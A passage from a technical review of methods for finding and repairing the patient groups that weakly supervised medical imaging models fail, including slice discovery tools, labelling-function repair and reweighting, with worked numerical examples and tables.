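| Chest X-rays | 0.765 (0.747–0.784) | 0.695 |
| EEG | 0.697 (0.605–0.784) | 0.532 |

These scores come from predictions simulated to have sensitivity and specificity of 40% inside the slice and 80% outside it. Results were often worse with trained models, which usually have smaller differences in performance between groups and may have other weaknesses that nobody planted. A high precision-at-10 doesn't mean that the cluster contains most of the slice.

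Only 30 of the chest X-ray settings and 10 of the EEG settings combined noisy labels with a trained model. There were 55 noisy-label X-ray settings with simulated predictions, so in the other 25 the trained models probably didn't do badly enough on the slice to qualify. That would fit the theory that models tolerate random label errors well if fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

The tests may also have rewarded Domino for finding bad labels rather than bad predictions. Suppose 30% of a slice's labels are wrong at random, but the model hasn't learned these errors and predicts correctly for every patient. If the labels used for the search contain the same errors, the model still disagrees with 30% of them, and the slice stands out. The paper defines its training and validation data as coming from the same distribution, which suggests that the search labels did contain the errors, but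 it doesn't state this explicitly. Finding a group of bad labels is useful, but Domino can't find them through such disagreements once the model has learned to reproduce them.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions from a slice

A cluster of images is only useful if someone can work out what its members have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of 20 everyday photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where a model failed. The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these new photographs was at least 20 points lower than on the whole class.

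By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's clusters were correct, compared with 49% for another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random samples of the model's errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random samples was statistically significant.

Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions based on the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the errors within a group, even if the model does well on the rest of it. Three students described each cluster, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of them. Clinicians looking at scans might agree more often, but they could be misled in the same way, so they should check a suspected pattern on new cases.

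### Slice discovery on medical images since 2024

Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, ran such a check on chest X-rays. Their method clusters cases by the classifier's own features and ranks the clusters by the squared difference between prediction and label. It recovered the chest-drain shortcut, which led them to an explanation for a known difference in accuracy between men and women. In one of their two datasets, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. When they gave both sexes the same share of drains in the test set, the difference in accuracy was no longer significant.

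For atelectasis, the images in the best and worst clusters seemed to differ in whether they showed heart monitor cables. The researchers labelled 100 random images from each cluster, separately for patients with and without the disease. Among patients without it, cables appeared in 95% of the images in the worst cluster and 10% in the best. Among patients with it, they appeared in 50% of the images in the worst cluster and 99% in the best. The model had apparently learned to treat the cables as a sign of disease, and the researchers needed only 400 labelled images to support this.

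*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) removed the labels from Domino's mixture model, so that it forms clusters from embeddings and predictions alone. On chest X-rays, the modified method repeatedly found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups were near 90%. No group defined by recorded attributes such as age and sex had accuracy that low.

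Part of this difference comes from how the method forms its groups. On skin photographs, Bissoto and colleagues found a cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the model was only 5% accurate, so it must have classified almost all of the benign lesions as malignant. Clustering based partly on predictions can group a model's false alarms together, which dividing patients by age or sex would not do. The cluster may still show which benign lesions the model tends to misclassify, but its accuracy is not directly comparable with that of a group defined by age.

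The clusters of chest X-rays also matched the recorded attributes poorly. A follow-up, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), describes each cluster by the attributes that are unusually common in it and reports statistically significant associations for many clusters. But with thousands of images, even a weak association can be statistically significant.

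Another approach clusters images without using the model. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) measured how much fine and coarse detail each X-ray contains and clustered images with similar profiles. Accuracy varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same size and disease mix, sometimes nearly twice as much. The test set pooled four datasets, so some clusters may just reflect differences in equipment between hospitals. Programs extracted the labels for two of the datasets, CheXpert and NIH ChestX-ray14, from reports, so low accuracy in a cluster could mean that the model fails there or that the labels are wrong.

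### How far success rates have moved

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model a larger role. It retrieves the report sentences that best match the difference between correctly and wrongly classified images. GPT-4o reads these sentences and proposes attributes that the classifier may rely on, and the method then tests whether images without each attribute have a higher error rate. The known slices were collapsed lungs without drains in a set of chest X-rays, and cancers or other abnormalities without calcium deposits in two sets of mammograms. Precision-at-10 was 50% higher than with Domino and one other method.

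*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores. It uses models that first predict describable features, such as a bird's size, and then predict the class from those features alone. The method clusters misclassified cases by the features that caused the errors. Its precision-at-10 ranged from 0.78 to 1.00 on four non-medical datasets, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino on the same models. The method needs labels for the features as well as the classes. In a hospital, clinicians or labelling functions would have to supply the feature labels, and the labelling functions might have gaps of their own.

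These results show progress, but each study used only a few datasets with one or two known slices, so they don't show how many of the original 1,235 slices the newer methods would find. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for relying mainly on simplified shortcuts, such as a bird's background. The tests of LADDER and CB-SLICE also used shortcuts and rare groups rather than wrong labels, so the improvement since 2022 may not extend to noisy-label slices.

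### When the test labels have the same gap

In the earlier example of 1,000 diseased patients, the labelling functions found 90% of typical cases and 10% of atypical ones. The cases they missed were labelled negative by default, so a model that could tell the two forms apart learned to score typical cases 0.9 and atypical ones 0.1. Suppose the test patients have the same mix and get their labels from the same functions, and that Domino separates the two forms perfectly. Domino then ranks the clusters by the difference between the average score and the average label.

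| Cluster | Average score | Average label from the functions | Difference | Average gold label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Atypical | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Neither cluster looks like a problem with the functions' labels, even though the atypical cluster is clearly worse with gold labels. Better embeddings would not help, because the clusters in this example are already perfect.

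Reviewing individual errors would reveal slightly more. At a threshold of 0.5, the model disagrees with the functions' labels on 100 of the 1,000 patients. In 90 of these cases, the functions wrongly labelled a typical patient negative and the model is right. The other ten are atypical patients whom the functions found and the model missed. A clinician who examined all 100 scans might notice that these ten had the same unusual form. If the functions had found no atypical patients, the review would include none of these misses, even though the model would be failing the whole group.

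CB-SLICE clusters only the cases that count as errors according to the labels, so its search would leave out the 90 atypical patients with wrong labels. LADDER compares correctly and wrongly classified images, and would treat those 90 as correctly classified. The methods of Bissoto and colleagues and Halimi and colleagues don't use labels to form clusters, so they could still form the right one, but they would score it with the same faulty labels. Wrong labels can also lead to a poor choice of threshold, as in the mammography experiment.

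Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that Domino could give developers a false sense of security and advise also testing on accurately labelled, representative data.

### The cost of a random sample

Gold labels for a random sample would avoid the problem, but the sample would have to be large. Suppose a slice contains 5% of patients, and 2% of the patients in the slice have the disease. A sample of 10,000 patients would include about 500 from the slice, of whom only about ten would have the disease. By chance, that number could plausibly range from four to 17.

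If the model detects five of ten diseased patients in the slice, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity there runs from 19% to 81%, which is too wide to distinguish a serious failure from normal performance. Detecting a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 50% would take roughly 20 diseased members, and finding that many would mean checking about 20,000 patients. At the 98 seconds per chest X-ray that Dunnmon and colleagues assumed, one radiologist would need about 540 hours to read one X-ray per patient.

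This also assumes that the developer knows which patients belong to the slice. Otherwise, the slice's ten diseased patients are mixed with about 190 others who have the disease. If the model detected 80% of the others and none of the ten, its overall sensitivity would be 76%.

### Checks that need few or no gold labels

A developer can reduce this cost by using the votes and unlabelled cases to decide where to look. The table compares the main options for the same slice.

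| Check | Gold labels needed | Can it find shared abstentions? | Can it find shared wrong votes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by recorded group | None | Yes, if the records identify the group | No |
| Clusters of abstentions | None | Yes, if the cases look alike | No |
| Expert review of one cluster | About 150 for a likely first case of disease | Yes | Yes, if the expert reviews the right cluster |
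| Random sample from the slice | About 500 for ten diseased patients | Yes | Yes |
| Random sample of all patients | About 10,000 for ten diseased patients in the slice | Yes | Yes |

Coverage by group is the easiest check, because it needs only the label matrix and an attribute such as age, hospital or scanner make. Suppose the functions vote on 95% of all patients, but on 98% of those outside the slice and 38% of those in it. The overall figure hides this gap. With 500 patients in the slice, the margin of error for the 38% is only about four points. The developer has to count the votes before the pipeline turns blanks into negatives.

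Low coverage doesn't prove the model fails, because coverage expansion may make up for the missing votes. The comparison is also harder to interpret when functions can only vote positive, as with Murin's diagnosis-code rules. Their coverage is the share of patients they flag, so a low figure could mean that the group is healthier or that the rules miss cases of the disease in that group. An outside estimate of how common the disease is in each group would help distinguish these explanations.

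If the records don't identify the group, the developer can search for clusters of abstentions. The developer could adapt Domino's mixture model by replacing the label and the prediction with a single yes-or-no variable, whether any function voted. If a system left 550 of 50,000 X-rays without votes and these were scattered at random, a cluster of 500 similar X-rays would contain five or six of them. If 300 of the 500 had no votes, the cluster would almost certainly reflect a systematic gap. None of the slice discovery studies described above tested this use, so its success rate is unknown.

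Reports without votes will often cluster in a text embedding because they lack the words that the functions search for. If the matching images also cluster, that is more worrying for a model that reads images, because the model can probably distinguish the group too.

Neither check can detect a group on which all the functions vote wrongly, because the group's coverage is complete. An expert can detect one by reading unlabelled cases from each cluster without seeing the votes or the model's predictions. The number of cases needed depends on how common the disease is in the cluster. If 30% of patients have it, 20 cases will almost certainly include at least one patient with the disease. If only 2% have it, 20 cases have a one in three chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires about 150. Finding a single missed patient shows that the model can fail in that cluster, but not how often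 it does.

To measure how often a model fails patients in a suspected slice, the developer can sample from that slice alone, which takes about 500 cases to find ten diseased patients instead of 10,000. Olesen and colleagues' study of heart-monitor cables shows that a well-chosen comparison can require little labelling. However, they used the dataset's own labels to choose the best and worst clusters. Where those labels may have a gap, it is safer to choose by low coverage or an expert's suspicion.

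Sampling mostly high-scoring patients would find disease faster, but it can make the model appear to miss fewer patients than it does unless the developer corrects for the sampling. Suppose the model flags 20 of the 500 patients in the slice. An expert reads all 20 and finds five with the disease, then reads a random 60 of the other 480 and finds one more. Without a correction, the model appears to have found five of six, or 83%. But each of the 60 represents eight unflagged patients, so the one miss counts as about eight, and the estimated sensitivity is 5/13, or 38%. Most of the uncertainty in this estimate comes from relying on that one patient, so any further reading should go to unflagged patients.

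## Tests of methods for repairing labels and models

A developer can repair a labelling gap in the labelling functions, the label model, the training set or the end model. Researchers have tested methods for each, mostly on product reviews, news stories and other public text, and they usually report average scores for a whole dataset. Of the studies below, only one used patients' data, and only one searched for groups that nobody had named in advance. Methods that act late in the pipeline tend to require labels that are already correct for the group that needs help.

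### Adding and repairing labelling functions

The simplest repair is to write a new function for the missed group. In the earlier example of 1,000 diseased patients, the functions found 90% of the 900 typical cases and 10% of the 100 atypical ones, and the pipeline marked the rest negative. Suppose a new function finds a share s of the atypical patients, independently of the old functions. The proportion of atypical patients with a positive label then rises from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9(1 − s). An end model that recognises the atypical form will start to flag these patients once more than half of them have positive labels. This requires s to be above 0.44, so even a fairly crude rule could be enough.

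This calculation assumes that the old functions abstain on the patients they miss. If they vote "normal" instead, they may outvote the new function. In the example of the missed tenth, three functions agreed on a wrong label, and the label model gave that label odds of more than 9,000 to 1. A new function with an accuracy of 99% would divide those odds by 99, leaving them at more than 90 to 1, so someone would have to change the old functions.

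Li, Gilad and colleagues (2025) automated such changes in *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data*, using a small set of gold labels. Their program treats each function as a tree of yes-or-no conditions that ends in a vote or an abstention. It finds the smallest number of votes on the gold-labelled cases that must change for each case to get enough votes, most of them right, and for each function to be mostly right. It then makes those changes by adding conditions to the functions, such as whether the text contains a certain word. For example, one function voted "positive" for any product review that mentioned "star" or "stars". The repaired version votes "negative" if the review also contains "one".

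With at most 150 gold labels, the repairs raised the accuracy of the combined labels on eight of nine text datasets, none of which contained patient records. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 69.3% with one label model and from 61.9% to 68.8% with another, but only from 68.5% to 69.0% with a majority vote. Much of the benefit therefore came from raising the accuracy of label models that had done worse than a majority vote on the original functions.

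In each test, the label model had got half of the gold-labelled cases wrong, and finding such cases can be expensive. Suppose the 1,000 diseased patients belong to a population of 10,000, and the other 9,000 are healthy and correctly labelled. The 180 wrong labels are then 1.8% of the total, so an expert would have to check about 4,200 patients to find 75 of them. About half of the 75 would be atypical, so the program would have plenty of evidence about the gap. A random sample of 150 patients would contain only one or two atypical cases.

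A repair can also fit the gold-labelled cases too closely. Another function voted "negative" for reviews that contained "money", among other words, so it mislabelled a review in which a happy customer called a pool the best money they had ever spent. That review also contained "yes", so the repaired function votes "positive" whenever both words appear, even in a complaint. A similar repair to LF_pneumo might make it vote "normal" whenever a report contains "no", and so mislabel a report of "no fluid, large pneumothorax".

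### Spreading labels from patients chosen for a clinician

Some patterns are hard to express as rules. A clinician may describe a trace of a child's oxygen level as "jagged" without being able to define the word. In *Automating Weak Label Generation for Data Programming with Clinicians in the Loop*, Park, Pugh and colleagues (2024) asked for labels instead of rules. Their algorithm picks a small set of representative cases, a clinician labels them, and every other case takes the label of the representative it most resembles. Repeating this from different random starting points produces several sets of labels. Each set acts as one labelling function, and a label model or a majority vote combines them.

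The test used 3,265 low-oxygen alarms from a hospital study of 100 children. The task was to decide which alarms a monitor could safely silence. For comparison, the test also used 62 functions that clinicians had written for the same alarms. One of these votes against silencing an alarm if the heart rate stays above 220 beats per minute for more than ten seconds. The table gives the accuracy of the combined labels.

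| Source of the labels | Majority vote | Snorkel |
|---|---|---|
| 62 clinician-written functions | 63.0% | 46.7% |
| 54 labelled alarms | 80.7% | 74.6% |
| 134 labelled alarms | 80.8% | 64.2% |

Labelling 134 alarms at 54 seconds each takes about two hours, compared with 49 hours for the full set. But the extra labels barely helped the majority vote, and Snorkel's accuracy fell by ten points. Park and colleagues attribute the uneven results to noise in their method. The functions also use the same similarity measure, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. The scores do not show how often the method would silence an alarm that needed action, or whether it worked equally well for all the children.

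The method can be used without knowing which group the functions miss. A random sample of 54 alarms has only a 42% chance of including any member of a group that makes up 1% of the data. The algorithm instead starts with representatives chosen so that every case lies within a fixed distance of one, so a group that looks unlike all the others has at least one representative. This does not help a group that the distance measure doesn't separate from other patients. Later steps also move the representatives to reduce the total distance, which depends mostly on the larger groups.

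A second test shows that a method can still miss a small group entirely. The task was to identify the body part in photographs that patients had taken of their skin. The researchers first removed ears, breasts, genitalia and buttocks, which each had fewer than 100 images, leaving 6,293 photographs. With 116 labelled photographs, Snorkel identified none of the 352 photographs in the "neck and/or shoulders" class, so its F1 score for that class was zero. Its labels for the class were still 94.4% accurate, the same as if it had never used the class. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because armpits had only 185 photographs but an F1 score of 0.403 in the same test.

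### Functions written by language models

The 2026 system of Lam and colleagues needs gold labels for about 1.5% of the data. GPT-4.1 writes rules that search for words, and the system trains small classifiers on the gold labels to serve as further functions. Each classifier votes only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, which the system chooses by maximising

(1 + β²) × precision × coverage / (β² × precision + coverage).

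Precision here is the share of a function's votes that are right. With the default β of 0.1, the formula strongly favours precision over coverage. A threshold that gives 95% precision and 50% coverage scores 0.94, while one that gives 90% precision and 90% coverage scores 0.90. The system would choose the first, which gains five points of precision but makes the function abstain on another 40% of cases. Those cases could include most patients in an unusual group.

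The system also discards any function whose accuracy is below 0.9 times that of the best function of its type. If the best is 95% accurate, the cut-off is 85.5%. A function that labels only atypical patients and is right 80% of the time would be discarded, even if no other function could label those patients. If too few functions of one type remain, the system generates more, guided by low coverage and by disagreement between functions. These signals could reveal a group of patients on which the functions abstain or conflict, but not one to which they assign the same wrong label.

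The results on biomedical text were weaker than those on everyday text. Coverage was complete on seven of nine datasets but 93.0% on ChemProt, a dataset of interactions between chemicals and proteins. The combined labels for ChemProt had an F1 score of 0.509, well above the best earlier generator's 0.338 but too low for most clinical uses. The study did not include patient records or test the system on a known gap.

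Functions written by a language model may also need repair. In Li and colleagues' tests, a GPT-4 model wrote a rule that classed text messages as genuine if they contained words such as "call" or "message", which are also common in spam. Their program corrected this rule and improved the model's functions on eight of nine datasets.

### Changing the label model

Liger, the 2022 label model of Chen and colleagues, estimates accuracies region by region and tries to fill in abstentions. When a function abstains on a case, Liger copies that function's vote from the nearest case on which it voted, provided the two cases are close enough. Liger scored 14.1 points higher than standard weak supervision across six text and video tasks, none of which was clinical.

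Copying votes could help the atypical patients if the old functions abstained on most of them. The developer could copy the positive votes from the ten patients the functions found to the other 90. But if a function can only vote positive, as with Murin's diagnosis-code rules, any healthy patients nearby who receive its copied votes will get positive ones. The developer therefore has to set the maximum distance for copying carefully. Copying also doesn't help patients who already have wrong votes.

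Shin and colleagues proposed a correction for labelling functions that work better for one group than for another. It builds on their model, in which a function's accuracy falls with distance from its best point. The method first estimates each function's accuracy in both groups from agreement between the functions. If the difference is large enough, it shifts the features of the group with lower accuracy to resemble those of the other group, then gives each person the function's vote for their nearest neighbour in that other group. One version skips the shift and uses only the nearest neighbour. The other two shift the features by optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least total movement, using either a linear or a more flexible map.

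The table gives results for a bank's marketing data and the Adult census data. The gap is the difference in sensitivity between the two groups.

| Training labels | Bank: accuracy, F1, gap | Census: accuracy, F1, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.674, 0.258, 0.450 | 0.717, 0.587, 0.325 |
| Nearest neighbour only | 0.876, 0.550, 0.064 | 0.720, 0.592, 0.273 |
| Linear map | 0.892, 0.304, 0.124 | 0.560, 0.472, 0.980 |
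| Flexible map | 0.847, 0.515, 0.080 | 0.723, 0.590, 0.261 |
| True labels | 0.912, 0.518, 0.117 | 0.824, 0.564, 0.331 |

On the bank data, all three versions greatly improved accuracy and reduced the gap, and the simplest version gave the best F1 score and the smallest gap. On the census data, the linear map made the results much worse. The gap was 0.980, which means that the model found nearly all the positive cases in one group and almost none in the other. Shin and colleagues suspect that categories coded as columns of zeros and ones distorted the distances between people. When they rewrote each record as sentences and used a language model's embeddings instead, the linear map gave a gap of 0.138. Hospital records also contain many coded categories, so a developer would need gold labels from both groups to check for the same failure.

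The gap between groups can shrink without making the worse-served group better off. On a dataset of online comments, the flexible map reduced the gap from 0.546 to 0.026, mainly because the model missed almost all the positive comments. F1 fell from 0.223 to 0.047. About 10% of the comments were positive, so these scores imply that the share of positives the model found fell from roughly 21% to 3%.

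Matching the groups' distributions could also hide real differences in disease. Suppose 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have a disease. If the method maps the older group exactly onto the younger one, at most 10% of older patients can be matched to younger patients with the disease. At least two thirds of the older patients with the disease would then be matched to younger patients without it, and would probably get the same votes as those patients. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the groups differ only in their recorded features.

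Shin and colleagues also tested the correction on groups that nobody had specified. They ran Domino on five public datasets, using the label model's output in place of true labels, and treated the two slices it found as the groups. On a mushroom task, F1 rose from 0.866 to 0.935 with the flexible map but fell to 0.790 with the nearest-neighbour version. On a census task, F1 was 0.551 before the correction and between 0.547 and 0.568 after it. In this set-up, Domino compares the label model's labels with the label model's probabilities, so it picks out cases on which that model is unsure. It would miss a group to which all the functions give the same wrong label.

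### Keeping only the labels that match their neighbours

Another approach leaves the labels unchanged and trains on fewer of them. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag, 2022) compares each case's label with the labels of its 20 nearest neighbours in an embedding space. It scores the case by how much more often the neighbours' labels differ from its own than they would if labels were assigned at random, then keeps the cases with the lowest scores.

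Keeping only a selected share of the cases for training improved accuracy in 61 of 70 combinations of seven text datasets, five label models and two end models. The mean gain over all 70 was 3.65 points. The researchers used gold labels to choose what share to keep, and 100 gold labels worked about as well as thousands. With no gold labels, keeping 60% of the cases gave a median gain of 1.7 points. On a separate task about chemicals and diseases in biomedical abstracts, F1 rose from 58.20 to 61.14 when the embeddings came from a model trained on biomedical text. None of the datasets contained patient records.

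Lang and colleagues explain the gain with an error bound that, for a fixed mix of labels, is proportional to

1 / [(1 − α − γ)√n],

where n is the number of labelled cases, α is the share of positive labels that are wrong and γ is the share of negative labels that are wrong. Suppose a developer keeps 6,000 of 10,000 cases and α + γ falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The smaller sample raises the bound by 29%, but the cleaner labels more than make up for it, and the bound falls by 14% overall.

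The bound was inspired by chest X-ray projects that take labels from reports and train on images. It assumes that, among patients with the same true label, the content of the report is unrelated to the image. The theory therefore excludes cases where labelling errors are concentrated in patients who look different on the scan.

When there is such a gap, selection can remove the whole group. The table applies the scoring formula to the population of 10,000, assuming that each patient's neighbours all belong to the patient's own group (typical, atypical or healthy), have that group's average mix of labels, and count equally.

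| Patients | Number | Label | Neighbours with a different label | Expected by chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, found | 810 | positive | 2 | 18.4 | −13.3 |
| Healthy | 9,000 | negative | 0 | 1.6 | −1.3 |
| Atypical, found | 10 | positive | 18 | 18.4 | −0.3 |
| Atypical, missed | 90 | negative | 2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Typical, missed | 90 | negative | 18 | 1.6 | 13.3 |

Keeping the best 60% retains the 810 correctly labelled typical patients and 5,190 healthy ones. It removes the 90 typical patients with wrong labels, as intended, but also all 100 atypical patients. The accuracy of the training labels rises to 100%, but the end model is trained without any examples of the atypical form.

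This may still be better than keeping the wrong labels, as it was in Ceccon and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, unless atypical disease looks more like a healthy scan than like typical disease. Lang and colleagues warn that selection can bias the training data further, and recommend gold labels for validation and separate checks on patient groups where the stakes are high. Liu and colleagues' retraining method carries a similar risk because it keeps the cases on which a model is most confident.

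### Giving a weak group more capacity or more weight

In *Slice-based Learning*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) changed the end model instead. A developer writes short programs, called slicing functions, that mark which cases belong to a slice. For each slice, the network learns to predict membership from the input, and an "expert" component learns from that slice's cases alone. The network then combines the experts, giving more weight to those that make confident predictions and those whose slice probably includes the case. The slicing functions do not have to run on new patients, so a hospital could use reports to define a slice even if a new scan has no report when the model reads it.

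On two language tasks and one that detects cyclists in driving videos, the average gain across slices was between 2.3 and 4.6 points, and the largest gain on any slice was 19.0 points. These tasks used ordinary training labels. The researchers also trained on labels from labelling functions for the task about chemicals and diseases, where overall F1 rose from 56.4 to 57.7. For that task, they reused the labelling functions as slicing functions, so each slice contained the cases that one function recognised. A group on which every function abstained would not have belonged to any slice.

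If a slice's labels are mostly wrong, its expert learns the wrong answer. An expert for the 100 atypical patients would train on 90 negative labels and ten positive ones, and would learn to classify the group as healthy. The method would also help the network to tell atypical patients from typical ones, and that ability allows a model to copy the gap.

A simpler remedy is to give a group more weight in the training loss. As a comparison, Chen and colleagues multiplied the loss on low-scoring slices by 2, 20, 50 or 100 and kept the best setting. On average, slice scores rose by 0.4 and 4.2 points on the two language tasks and fell by 1.7 points on the cyclist task. They did not test this on groups with wrong labels, but the running example illustrates what could happen.

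Suppose the end model can't distinguish the two forms of the disease and gives all 1,000 diseased patients the same score. If the atypical patients have weight k and the others have weight 1, training pushes that score towards

(810 + 10k) / (900 + 100k).

Without reweighting, the score is 0.82 and the model flags everyone. The score falls to 0.75 when the atypical group gets twice the weight (k = 2), to 0.5 at k = 9 and to 0.35 at k = 20. A developer who chose k = 20 to help the atypical group would therefore make the model miss every diseased patient, including the typical ones.

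Reweighting also affects a model that can partly distinguish the two forms. It lowers the likelihood ratio at which the model starts to miss patients from 9 to 9/k, or 2.25 when k = 4.

Some training methods choose the weights automatically, concentrating on the group with the highest loss. If every patient gets a score of 0.82, the average logarithmic loss is 0.35 for typical patients and 1.56 for atypical ones. The model classifies both groups correctly, but the atypical group has a higher loss because its labels are wrong. If the model can't tell the two forms of the disease apart, minimising the higher loss lowers the shared score to 0.5. If it can, it learns a score of 0.9 for typical patients and 0.1 for atypical ones, which reduces both losses to 0.33 but reproduces the gap between the groups.

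Reweighting makes more sense if the pipeline drops the patients on whom the functions abstain, because the extra weight then goes only to the ten atypical patients with correct labels.

### What each method has to be told

The table shows what information each method needs and whether it can correct a group to which all the labelling functions give the same wrong label.

| Method | Must know the group? | Gold labels needed | Can correct shared wrong votes? |
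|---|---|---|---|
| New functions for the group | Yes | None, but useful for checking | Only if they can outvote the old functions |
| Repair of old functions | No | Up to 150 in the tests, half of them known errors | Yes, if they include the group |
| Labels spread from chosen patients | No | 54 or 134 for the alarms | Yes, if they include the group |
| Automatically generated functions | No | About 1.5% of the data | Possibly, if they include the group |
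| Accuracies by region | No, but needs the share of positives in each region | None | No |
| Shin and colleagues' correction | Yes, or a slice found by a search | None | No |
| Subset selection | No | None, or about 100 to choose how much to keep | No, but it may remove the group |
| Slice-based learning | Yes | None, but the slice's labels must be mostly right | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | None, but the group's labels must be mostly right | No |

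A developer who knows the group but has no gold labels for it can't tell whether the group needs more weight or different labels. Reading a small sample of the group's cases would usually show which it needs if the disease is common in the group. If the labels are mostly wrong and nobody can replace them, dropping them is safer than giving them more weight.
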